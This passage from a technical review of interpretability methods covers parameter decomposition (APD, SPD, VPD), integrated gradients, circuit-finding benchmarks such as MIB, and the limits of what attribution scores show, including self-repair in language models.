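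They concede that this isn't quite right for the five-input network, where each output's bias belongs with one column of W. But in other networks, splitting the biases would be wrong. For example, a neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) might serve two functions, one for each input. Each function's component would need the full bias of −1 to run that function alone. The two biases would then add up to −2 instead of the original −1, which violates faithfulness. The shared bias therefore needs its own component, which is active whenever either function is.

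In layer-to-layer attribution, folding biases into the weights made the scores add up. In attribution to weights, it would let training determine which biases belong to a single mechanism and which are shared by several.

### Learned importance instead of gradients

Three of the same researchers replaced APD within six months. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list three problems with APD: each component takes as much memory as the whole network, the results depend heavily on how many components the user allows to be active, and gradients are often poor estimates of what ablation would do.

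Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses smaller parts, writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads a single direction in the incoming activations and writes to a single direction in the outgoing ones. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

SPD predicts each subcomponent's importance with a small network instead of an attribution formula. The prediction, g, is between 0 and 1 and depends on the current input. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent stays intact if g = 1 and can shrink by any amount, even to zero, if g = 0. The model with these scaled subcomponents has to reproduce the original output, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. As a result, g stays high only for subcomponents whose removal would change the output.

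The random amounts matter because removing everything at once can hide an effect. If one subcomponent adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing. Removing them by different random amounts shows that both are in use.

Dividing importance between redundant parts still requires a convention. Suppose two subcomponents supply the redundant features in the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), where IG gave each feature 0.5. Under SPD, the output stays unchanged under every allowed shrinkage only if the two importances add up to at least 1. The penalty is the sum of gᵖ. The smallest penalty comes from giving one subcomponent 1 and the other 0 if p is below 1, and from giving each 0.5 if p is above 1. Learned importance thus avoids the zeros that a single gradient would give both subcomponents, but the split still depends on the researchers' arbitrary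 choice of p.

On the toy models, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey report cosine similarities of 1.000, with lengths at 99% and 101% of the correct values. SPD also worked on a three-layer network where APD had failed. APD had split the output matrix of the 100-function network into about 100 components, one per input, but SPD found a single rank-50 component that all the inputs share. The researchers now attribute APD's incorrect result to a badly chosen number of active components.

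SPD treats biases exactly as APD did, as one component that is always active, and leaves their decomposition for later.

### Gradients return to draw the connections

Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers and applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small. In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published the first decomposition of a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each word position.

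Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps SPD's learned importance but adds a search for the most damaging combination of removals, because the effects of random removals tend to cancel. Suppose 50 unimportant subcomponents each add 1 to an output and 50 others each subtract 1. Shrinking each one by a random amount typically changes the output by about 3. An adversarial search can remove only the ones that add, which changes the output by 50.

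The adversarial search greatly changes how many subcomponents an explanation needs. For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Without the adversary, six subcomponents are enough to raise this to 0.895, but the probability falls below 0.0005 when an adversary chooses how much of the other subcomponents to keep. Pruning with the adversary keeps 150 subcomponents, and the probability stays at 0.443 under attack. VPD's own decomposition is only partly robust, and a longer search still finds removals that severely degrade the model's output.

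VPD still uses gradient attribution to measure the connections between subcomponents after it has chosen them. Each connection's strength is the source's activation times the target's gradient with respect to that activation, times the source's importance. This is gradient times input with an extra factor and without integration. The calculation blocks gradients through all other subcomponents, so it measures only direct effects. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it underestimates connections through saturated attention, the same weakness that led them to stop using gradients to choose components.

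They also say that working with weights avoids having to choose a baseline in activation space. That is true of the ablations, although shrinking a subcomponent towards zero uses zero weights as the baseline. It is less true of the connections, because multiplying a slope by the whole activation implicitly uses zero activation as the baseline.

VPD's losses cover only weight matrices, and its list of further limitations doesn't mention biases. For a model with biases, the choice is still between treating them as one component that is always on and folding them into the weight matrix as an extra column. With the extra column, the direction that a rank-one subcomponent reads could include the constant coordinate, which would add a fixed offset to the subcomponent's activation. The subcomponent could then be active on an input that doesn't contain its feature.

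## Tests on real networks

Bushnaq and colleagues folded biases into the weights so that they could map a whole network, with features as nodes and attribution scores as connections. Their method, the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), is still the main use of folded biases. They tested it on networks ranging from a toy model that does arithmetic to GPT-2 small.

### Sparser maps of toy networks

LIB looks for feature directions that connect to as few features in the next layer as possible. It starts with a layer's principal components. It then computes the gradients of the next layer's features over a dataset, rotates the axes to line up with the directions that affect the next layer, and removes those that have no effect on it.

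In each test, Bushnaq and colleagues compared this map with one that uses only the principal components. They ranked the connections by attribution score, deleted the weakest until the network's performance fell below a threshold, and counted how many remained, because a good set of features should need few connections.

The first network adds two numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It is a one-layer transformer with ReLU neurons and no layer normalisation. Such networks tend to represent each number as angles on several circles, each with its own frequency, and then add the angles. The researchers trained five copies from different random starts, and all reached 100% accuracy.

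In all five networks, LIB needed fewer connections than principal components did to keep 99.9% accuracy across the attention layer. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two.

LIB was also better at leaving out irrelevant directions. In the middle layer, the researchers found around 14 features with no apparent use among the principal components of the five networks, but only 3 among the LIB features. But the LIB features weren't clearly easier to interpret. Ideally, each feature would follow a single frequency. Among the 30 most important features of each network, LIB had more single-frequency features than the principal components in one network, fewer in another and the same number in the other three.

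The second test used small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, again trained from five random starts. They classified 46.6% to 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, a little better than the 41% that logistic regression achieves on raw pixels. LIB needed fewer connections than principal components did between every pair of layers in every network. In one network, keeping only 25 connections between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although two layers of 60 features have 3,600 possible connections.

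LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Given a random animal and a random vehicle, the direction in the final layer ranks them correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the network's full output.

The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance in this direction, so the direction might have had a second function. To check, the researchers replaced its value for each image with the average for the image's true group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some of that gain presumably came from the edit giving the network the correct animal-or-vehicle label. But the edit also erased all other information in the direction, and accuracy would probably have fallen if that information had been important.

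### A dense map of GPT-2

The method didn't work well on GPT-2 small. A word's position in the text explains about 97% of the variance in the first four LIB directions, but the principal components show much the same thing. Most of the other directions were hard to interpret. One responds most strongly to the start of surnames and brand names, as in "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware", but also to other text.

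With either set of features, the researchers could delete 80% to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a fairly large increase. Many connections still remained, since even 5% of the possible connections between two layers is about 29,000. LIB needed slightly fewer connections than principal components in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy.

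More data might have helped on GPT-2. On TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, the researchers could use a larger dataset, and LIB was consistently sparser in the attention and MLP layers. They didn't repeat this for GPT-2 because the map would have been unreadable even if the share of removable connections had risen from 80% to 90%.

The researchers' explanation is that LIB assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions, which may be false for language models. Sparse autoencoders don't make this assumption, and the researchers found the autoencoders' features easier to interpret than LIB's.

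These results are stronger evidence about the basis than about integrated gradients (IG). Both maps used the same attribution method, so the differences between them come from the choice of directions. Nobody ranked the connections by another method, such as ablating them one at a time, to see whether fewer would have been enough. If IG gave important connections low scores, any map would look dense.

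The scores also came from the single-gradient shortcut, which is only approximate for GPT-2. Every map used folded biases, so the experiments can't show whether folding helped.

The GPT-2 map recovered two known facts, which is modest evidence that the scores are sensible. GPT-2 gives the first position in a text an unusually large activation vector, and the map showed a strong connection from the first-position feature to the variance in layer normalisation. Attention often depends on word order, and the map showed position features influencing most attention outputs.

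### Finding circuits in GPT-2

Most tests of IG inside language models are limited to finding the connections the model needs for one task. They use a counterfactual input as the baseline, so biases receive no attribution.

To judge a circuit, researchers patch everything outside it with values from the counterfactual input. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (m − b′)/(b − b′)

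Here m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on the original input, and b′ is the full model's performance on the counterfactual input. Performance is often measured as a logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one. If the full model's logit difference is 3 on the original input and −1 on the counterfactual, a circuit with a logit difference of 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

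Hanna and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the connections in GPT-2 small: exact patching, edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG. They used each set of scores to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 connections, or up to 2,000 if none of the smaller ones was faithful.

| Task | Example prompt and answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Mary and John go out, and John gives something to: Mary | Exact patching quickly passes 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
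| Gender bias | The nurse said that: she | Exact patching leads up to 500 connections, but EAP and EAP-IG also pass 0.8 |
| Greater than | From the year 1741 to the year 17: any number above 41 | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 for small circuits |
| Capital and country | Tirana, the capital of: Albania | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject and verb | The keys on the cabinet: are | EAP's circuits are completely unfaithful below 1,000 connections |
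| Category | Diamonds, and other: gems | At 2,000 connections, the best EAP-IG circuit is fully faithful and EAP's is halfway there |

EAP failed on subject-verb agreement partly because it picked attention heads without picking any connections into them. Such a head receives only counterfactual values and adds nothing to the circuit, so the researchers removed these heads. This left EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 connections empty. The other methods gave a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP, which the circuit needs in order to be faithful.

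The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG does better than EAP because its scores are closer to those from exact patching. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact ones on every task, always higher than EAP's. But its errors weren't consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the connections agreed better with the exact ranking.

These results are compatible because most connections barely matter. An ordinary correlation depends mainly on the few largest scores, while a comparison of the full rankings gives equal weight to thousands of negligible connections. EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching on roughly the top 50 connections, which have the most effect on a small circuit.

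Earlier researchers had judged EAP by how many components its circuits shared with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues show that this can be misleading. The circuits for the category and capital tasks have a node overlap of 0.58 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

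Hanna and colleagues' comparison covers only whole attention heads and MLPs, so it doesn't show how accurate the scores are for the sparse-autoencoder features in Marks and colleagues' circuits.

### A common benchmark

Researchers had been testing their methods on different tasks with different measures. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to make the results comparable. Its circuit track has 12 combinations of model and task. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are finding the indirect object, addition and subtraction, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions.

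An attribution method ranks all the components, and MIB builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on, up to 100%. It calculates each circuit's faithfulness from the logit difference. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A ranking whose circuits all matched the model exactly would score about 1.

CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit can exaggerate the model's behaviour. Suppose three components change the logit difference by +4, −2 and +1, a total of 3. A circuit with only the first and third has a faithfulness of 5/3, or 1.67, because it leaves out the component that works against the right answer. This omission raises CPR, even though the circuit no longer behaves like the model. MIB separately measures how far a circuit is from exact agreement with the model, but the results below use CPR.

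CPR also gives small circuits very little weight. Circuits with at least half of the components take up half the horizontal axis, and those with up to 1% take up less than a hundredth of it. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit includes every component.

For these reasons, Arora and colleagues added a second score, compactness, in *Matryoshka Attribution* (September 2026). They count how often a circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one, and average this over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The step from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%, and exaggerating the logit difference does not raise the score.

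### How integrated gradients did

Arora and colleagues ran their own versions of the main methods on MIB. These are the methods' average scores on MIB's validation set for rankings of attention heads and MLP blocks. IG here means the average-gradient form.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| IG, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
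| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Exact patching, one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Learned binary masks | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Averaging the gradients clearly helps. Ten steps nearly triple the CPR of a single gradient and triple its compactness.

The table also shows that some models can need more than the five steps Hanna and colleagues found to be plenty for GPT-2. On the indirect-object task, going from five steps to ten raised Qwen's CPR from 0.25, the level of a random ranking, to 1.37, and Llama's from 0.39 to 1.52. GPT-2's rose only from 1.29 to 1.54. For rankings of connections, the average CPR rose from 1.56 to 1.61. The number of steps needed therefore depends on both the model and the parts being scored.

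With so few steps, the choice of points on the line also affects the scores. Hanna and colleagues' sum includes the clean input and leaves out the corrupted one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent circuits are, defines EAP-IG with a sum that does the reverse. In the earlier product example, where each variable should score 3, five steps give 3.6 with Hanna and colleagues' sum and 2.4 with the other.

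Expected gradients, here with the counterfactual input as the baseline, did as well as ten-step IG with a tenth as many gradient computations. It looks like the better use of computation if we want one ranking for a whole task.

Conductance, which fixes the average-gradient form's gap in completeness, made little difference on average, with a CPR of 0.83 at five steps compared with 0.82. Arora and colleagues conclude that the two methods agree strongly in practice, but the scores differed on some tasks. For Llama, conductance scored higher on indirect objects (0.62 against 0.39) and lower on addition (0.26 against 0.48). Both methods did badly with five steps, so a comparison with ten would be more informative.

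Surprisingly, IG beat exact patching, the method it is often meant to approximate. Exact patching measures each component's effect while everything else stays in place. A circuit removes most of the model at once, so a backup component that seemed useless when patched alone may matter. IG takes gradients at points where the whole input is partly counterfactual, which may be closer to the conditions inside a circuit.

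The reverse experiment, which restores one component at a time in the counterfactual run, did barely better than random, with a CPR of 0.28. A single restored component probably can't produce the right answer when the rest of the network is running on the counterfactual input.

### Changing the backward pass

The other gradient methods in the table, RelP, AttnLRP and GIM, each use a single gradient computed with modified rules. They descend from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that pass credit back through a network and are designed to keep the total constant.

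Some of RelP's rules give the same answer as integrating a single operation from zero. When two activations are multiplied, as in the gated MLPs of Llama and Qwen, RelP halves the gradient, as IG does. For GELU and SiLU neurons, it replaces the slope with the slope of the chord described in the section on baselines. In layer normalisation, it treats the divisor as a constant.

These rules make the scores add up to the change in the output when the path starts at zero. In the MIB tests, though, Arora and colleagues multiply the modified gradient by the difference between the original and counterfactual activations, so the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in the output.

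The methods differ most in how they handle attention. RelP treats the attention weights as constants, so components get credit for the information a head moves but not for determining which positions the head attends to. AttnLRP also gives credit to the queries and keys that set the attention weights, and halves the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied. GIM does the same but computes the gradient as if the attention were less concentrated.

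GIM changes the backward pass to counter saturation. Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions with scores of 5 and 0. It gives the first position 99.3% of its attention, and a small change in either score has almost no effect because the slope is only 0.007. GIM halves the scores during the backward pass, which makes the slope about five times as large, at 0.035, without changing the model's output.

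Whether a method gives credit for directing attention seems to matter a great deal on MIB. RelP had a CPR of 0.72, compared with 1.32 for AttnLRP and 1.31 for GIM. Restoring the ordinary gradient through RelP's queries and keys raised its score only to 0.85, so how a method passes credit through the queries and keys matters too. AttnLRP and GIM matched ten-step IG on CPR with a single backward pass per example, but did slightly worse on compactness.

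The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads in much the same order as Matryoshka Attribution, but ranked the MLP blocks differently.

### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka Attribution learns a ranking of components. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step draws a random number k of components to keep. The method converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with weight 0.7 contributes 70% of its normal activation and 30% of its counterfactual one. The method then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference.

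If three components have scores of 2, 0 and 0, a budget of 1 gives them weights of about 0.63, 0.19 and 0.19, and a budget of 2 gives them about 0.90, 0.55 and 0.55. Because the budget changes, one ranking has to work for circuits of every size, each nested inside the next like the dolls the method is named after.

The first training step is closely related to IG. All the scores are still zero, so every component has the same weight t, which is the budget divided by the number of components. The model is therefore at a point a fraction t of the way from the counterfactual to the original. Let g(t) be a component's slope times its change at that point. Averaged over all budgets, the first update is proportional to

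∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) × g(t) dt − the average of this integral over all components

Without the factor 6t(1 − t), the integral would be a form of IG. The factor gives the middle of the path 1.5 times the usual weight and gives the two ends no weight. Subtracting the average from each score keeps the ranking but makes the scores always sum to zero instead of to the change in the output. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 1 become 2, −1 and −1.

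This result holds for plain gradient descent with a large number of components. The main experiments instead used Adam, whose first step can depend almost entirely on the signs of the gradients. The choice of optimiser made little difference to rankings of heads and MLP blocks, where the CPR was 2.06 with Adam and 2.00 with plain gradient descent.

Arora and colleagues also ran the method without learning. This version had a CPR of 1.33 and a compactness of 0.47, almost the same as ten-step IG. Learning raised the CPR to 2.06 but compactness only to 0.48. So learning mostly increased the logit difference, and small circuits gave the right answer only slightly more often.

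The gap in CPR is much wider for connections. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that their method led MIB's official leaderboard with an average of 5.6, while the runner-up had 1.95. The leaderboard uses a secret test set, so they couldn't have tuned the ranking to its examples. But a CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits shift the logit difference 5.6 times as far as the full model does. Their validation results for connections show what this leaves out:

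| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, 10 steps | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| Edge Pruning, a learned mask | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, Adam | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, plain gradient descent | 6.36 | 0.93 |

EAP-IG beats the standard version of the new method on compactness, though its CPR is less than a quarter as high. Plain gradient descent removes almost all of the difference in compactness. Someone who wants a small circuit that gives the right answer would therefore do about as well with EAP-IG, which dates from 2024.

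Compactness scores are higher here than for heads and MLP blocks partly because there are more parts to choose from. GPT-2 small has only 157 heads, MLP blocks and inputs, so 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% of them all round down to zero. Circuits of those sizes are empty and almost always give the wrong answer, however the parts are ranked.

### Neurons and autoencoder features

Heads and MLP blocks are large units. An MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B contains thousands of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that individual neurons are fine-grained enough to give small circuits, without training sparse autoencoders first. It uses RelP to choose the neurons, and Arora and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that RelP finds neurons with real effects on a variety of tasks. RelP's poor results on MIB were for whole heads and MLP blocks, so they don't contradict this.

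Arora and colleagues tested neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on eight tasks, scoring each neuron separately at each word position. Four of the tasks involve subject-verb agreement and come from Marks and colleagues. The other four involve arithmetic with numbers, hours, weekdays or months. These are the averages over the eight tasks:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1.49 | 0.48 |
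| IG, 10 steps | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Learned binary masks | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, all budgets equally likely | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, mostly small budgets | 3.90 | 0.62 |

IG scores better than the standard Matryoshka method on compactness here. Training Matryoshka mostly on small budgets gives it a narrow lead over IG but lowers its CPR by more than a third.

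The two measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. A single gradient scores slightly higher than IG on CPR, but IG is clearly ahead on compactness, especially on the arithmetic tasks, where it scores between 0.49 and 0.55 and a single gradient scores between 0.27 and 0.38. Learned binary masks have over three times IG's CPR but less than half its compactness. They find large circuits that strongly favour the right answer, but they are poor at identifying the few neurons that matter most.

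Arora and colleagues ran the same tasks on sparse-autoencoder features, treating the autoencoder's error as a separate component. On the four agreement tasks, IG's CPR was between 1.27 and 1.56, somewhat lower than its 1.60 to 1.94 on neurons. Matryoshka Attribution reached 4.34 to 8.29. IG's lower scores on features don't show that neurons are the better unit, because MIB measures a circuit's size as a percentage of all available components, and one per cent of a large dictionary of features can be far more components than one per cent of the neurons.

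### Training on the test

Matryoshka Attribution gets much of its lead from optimising the logit difference, which CPR also measures. Arora and colleagues see this as a strength, because the user can choose the goal instead of accepting what a set of axioms implies. Their argument is fair if the goal is to find components that increase the logit difference. A researcher who wants to know how the model normally behaves would also need the components that reduce it.

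Hanna and colleagues had noticed the same problem on a smaller scale. On the category task, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 connections, but exact patching did not. They warned that the EAP-IG circuit might have reached this score by missing important heads that work against the right answer. To reduce this risk, they chose connections by the absolute value of their scores, so that connections with strongly negative scores could also be included.

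The choice of output can create a similar overlap between method and test. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that researchers often run EAP-IG on the Kullback-Leibler divergence and often judge the resulting circuits by it too. Good results then show that the method can find circuits whose output probabilities are close to the full model's. They are weaker evidence that the circuit works the same way as the full model, since different sets of components can produce similar probabilities.

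## What an attribution score cannot show

MIB tests whether a ranking of components helps researchers find a circuit. People often draw broader conclusions from the scores, which can be wrong even when the scores are exact and add up to the correct total. A high-scoring component may be unnecessary, a low-scoring one may matter, and the behaviour being studied may be a poor name for what a component does.

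### "Removing a high-scoring component changes the output"

A feature's attribution score can differ from the effect of removing that feature. For example, x₁ and x₂ are redundant in 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). Each gets half of the credit, but removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). If a method satisfies completeness and linearity, as IG does, using its scores alone to predict whether a slight increase in one feature would raise or lower the output may be no better than guessing.

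They treat the problem as a choice between two hypotheses about how the model behaves within a distance δ of the feature's actual value, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the chance that the user accepts the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the chance that the user accepts the second when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, and always choosing the second hypothesis gives 0 and 1. According to the theorem, no rule that uses only the scores can beat this trade-off:

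specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small interval around the actual value. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with straight-line pieces of any slope outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score. Let the baseline be 0, the input x = 1 and δ = 0.2. The three models below all output −4 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so by completeness IG gives x a score of 5 in each. Each model follows one straight line from x = 0 to x = 0.8 and another from there on.

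| Behaviour near x = 1 | Formula from x = 0.8 | Slope before x = 0.8 | IG score of x | Folded scores of x and the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | x | 6 | 5 | 1, 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 6.25 | 5 | 0, 1 |
| Falling | 2 − x | 6.5 | 5 | −1, 2 |

Since the first slope can be anything, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because in a sum of single-variable functions each feature's score depends only on its own function. A user who answers "falling" 70% of the time when the score is 5 will be right 70% of the time for the falling model and 30% for the rising model.

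In all three models, setting x to 0 lowers the output by 5. So the theorem is about inferring the effect of a small change from a score that depends on a distant baseline, not about removing a component completely. It's also a worst-case result, which proves that misleading models exist but not that training tends to produce them.

The same proof works for a hidden layer if we treat its activations as the inputs to the rest of the network, and it covers both layer IG and conductance. It doesn't formally cover the average-gradient form, which fails the completeness axiom, but that is no evidence that the form is reliable.

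The theorem does not apply to folded scores in ReLU networks because they always give the local slope, as the last column of the table shows. But they no longer show that the output rises by 5 from the baseline.

### How often the scores mislead

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For example, if f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. If the baselines have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, any complete method gives x a score of 0.4a − 1 at that point. The slope and the score have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

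Their general claim is that the sign is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time for models of this kind. The proof relies on the baselines having a mean of zero, but the printed statement omits this condition, and the claim can fail without it. The sign is wrong only about 1% of the time with a single baseline of 0.9, and about 15% of the time with the usual single baseline of 0.

For an empirical test, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, then checked these predictions by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets.

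On the three image datasets, every method performed about as well as random guessing. Each feature was a single pixel, so these results are weak evidence against IG in particular. The researchers also used only 20 steps to approximate IG, which may have added some numerical error.

A gradient can also be uninformative by the standard of *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), which counts an explanation as informative only if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. If all we know about the model is that it's differentiable, a gradient doesn't meet this standard, because it describes the model at one point and doesn't constrain its behavior further away.

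### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. To find out whether a feature matters locally, we can give it n random values within the interval and check whether the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, this test never flags an irrelevant feature, and it detects a relevant one with probability

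1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect a single relevant feature 92% of the time. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, the researchers estimate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution. Their first reason is that the method learns a ranking, so adding a constant to every score makes no difference. This isn't enough by itself, because two models with identical IG scores also have identical IG rankings, and discarding the scores' total can't recover missing information. Their second, stronger reason is that the method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, so its scores depend on how replacing some components changes the model's output.

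Anyone who claims that removing a component changes the output should remove it and state what replaced it. To support a claim about small changes, they should instead move the component's activation slightly in both directions while keeping everything before it fixed.

### "A low-scoring component is idle"

In each of these examples, the baseline is (0, 0) and the second component gets a score of zero:

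| Output | Actual values | Scores | Output now | Without the second | Without the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (3, 2) | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, x₂ gets no credit, but it's just as necessary as x₁, since removing either one lowers the output to 0.

In the second row, x₂ is a backup. It has no effect while x₁ is present, but it preserves two of the three units of output when x₁ is gone.

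The third row is a smooth version of XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Along the path, the slope for each input starts at 1 and ends at −1, so it averages to zero and each input gets a score of zero. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) trained a neural network on XOR and found that IG gives the same scores when both inputs are on and cancel each other as when both are off.

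Language models also seem to contain backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and might be expected to encourage backups.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. They first measured a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next word without passing through later components. They then replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the model has repaired the other 0.3.

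They found such repair in many heads in the later layers, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so removing the head improved its prediction.

Some of this repair requires no backup component. Removing a head usually shortens the residual-stream vector, and layer normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If the correct word has a score of 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, losing that effect lowers the score to 14.5. A 2% rise in the scaling factor then brings it up to about 14.8, so the score falls by only about 0.2 in total. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation may account for 30% of the repair of direct effects.

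They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that the components that seem to step in after an ablation were already working against the removed signal, and that the ablation only releases this opposition.

To test this, they asked four language models from different families whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these core neurons gradually, using a scale λ on which 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal from the opposite statement. They then measured the contribution of later directions, which mostly followed a straight line:

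contribution = own + γλ

A component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in a normal run, 1 when the signal is neutral and 2 when it is reversed. It follows the same rule in all three cases, even though it looks idle in the first and like a backup in the other two.

Of the 81 later directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in this example. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the responses fairly well at two values in between.

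The researchers chose these directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components. A factual true-or-false task is also much narrower than the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used. The new evidence convincingly explains some cases of self-repair, but it doesn't establish that all cases work this way.

To support the claim that a component is idle, a researcher could remove it once by itself and once after removing the high-scoring components. If removing it has no effect in either case, backup behaviour is less likely. The second test matters because IG scores and single ablations both miss x₂ in the max example.

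### "The score describes the component's own work"

When the output is a product, IG with a zero baseline divides the credit between the factors in proportion to their exponents, even though much of it belongs to them jointly. This matters in language models because their gated MLPs multiply activations. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a value of 8. The output is 4, and both factors score 2. They would also score 2 if the gate were 4 and the value 1. The score doesn't mean that the gate could produce 2 by itself, since the output would be zero without the value.

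*Explaining Explanations* proposes Integrated Hessians, which score pairs of variables. IG gives variable i a score, and that score is itself a function of all the variables. We can therefore apply IG a second time to find out how much variable j contributed to i's score. For two different variables, this gives

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ab × ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + ab(x − x′)) da db

The second derivative measures how the slope for one variable changes as the other variable changes. The scores for all pairs, including each variable paired with itself, add up to F(x) − F(x′).

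In the smooth XOR example at (1, 1), each input paired with itself scores 0.5, and the cross-scores, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁, are each −0.5. The total is still zero, but the negative cross-scores show that the inputs are cancelling each other. If both inputs are off, all four scores are zero.

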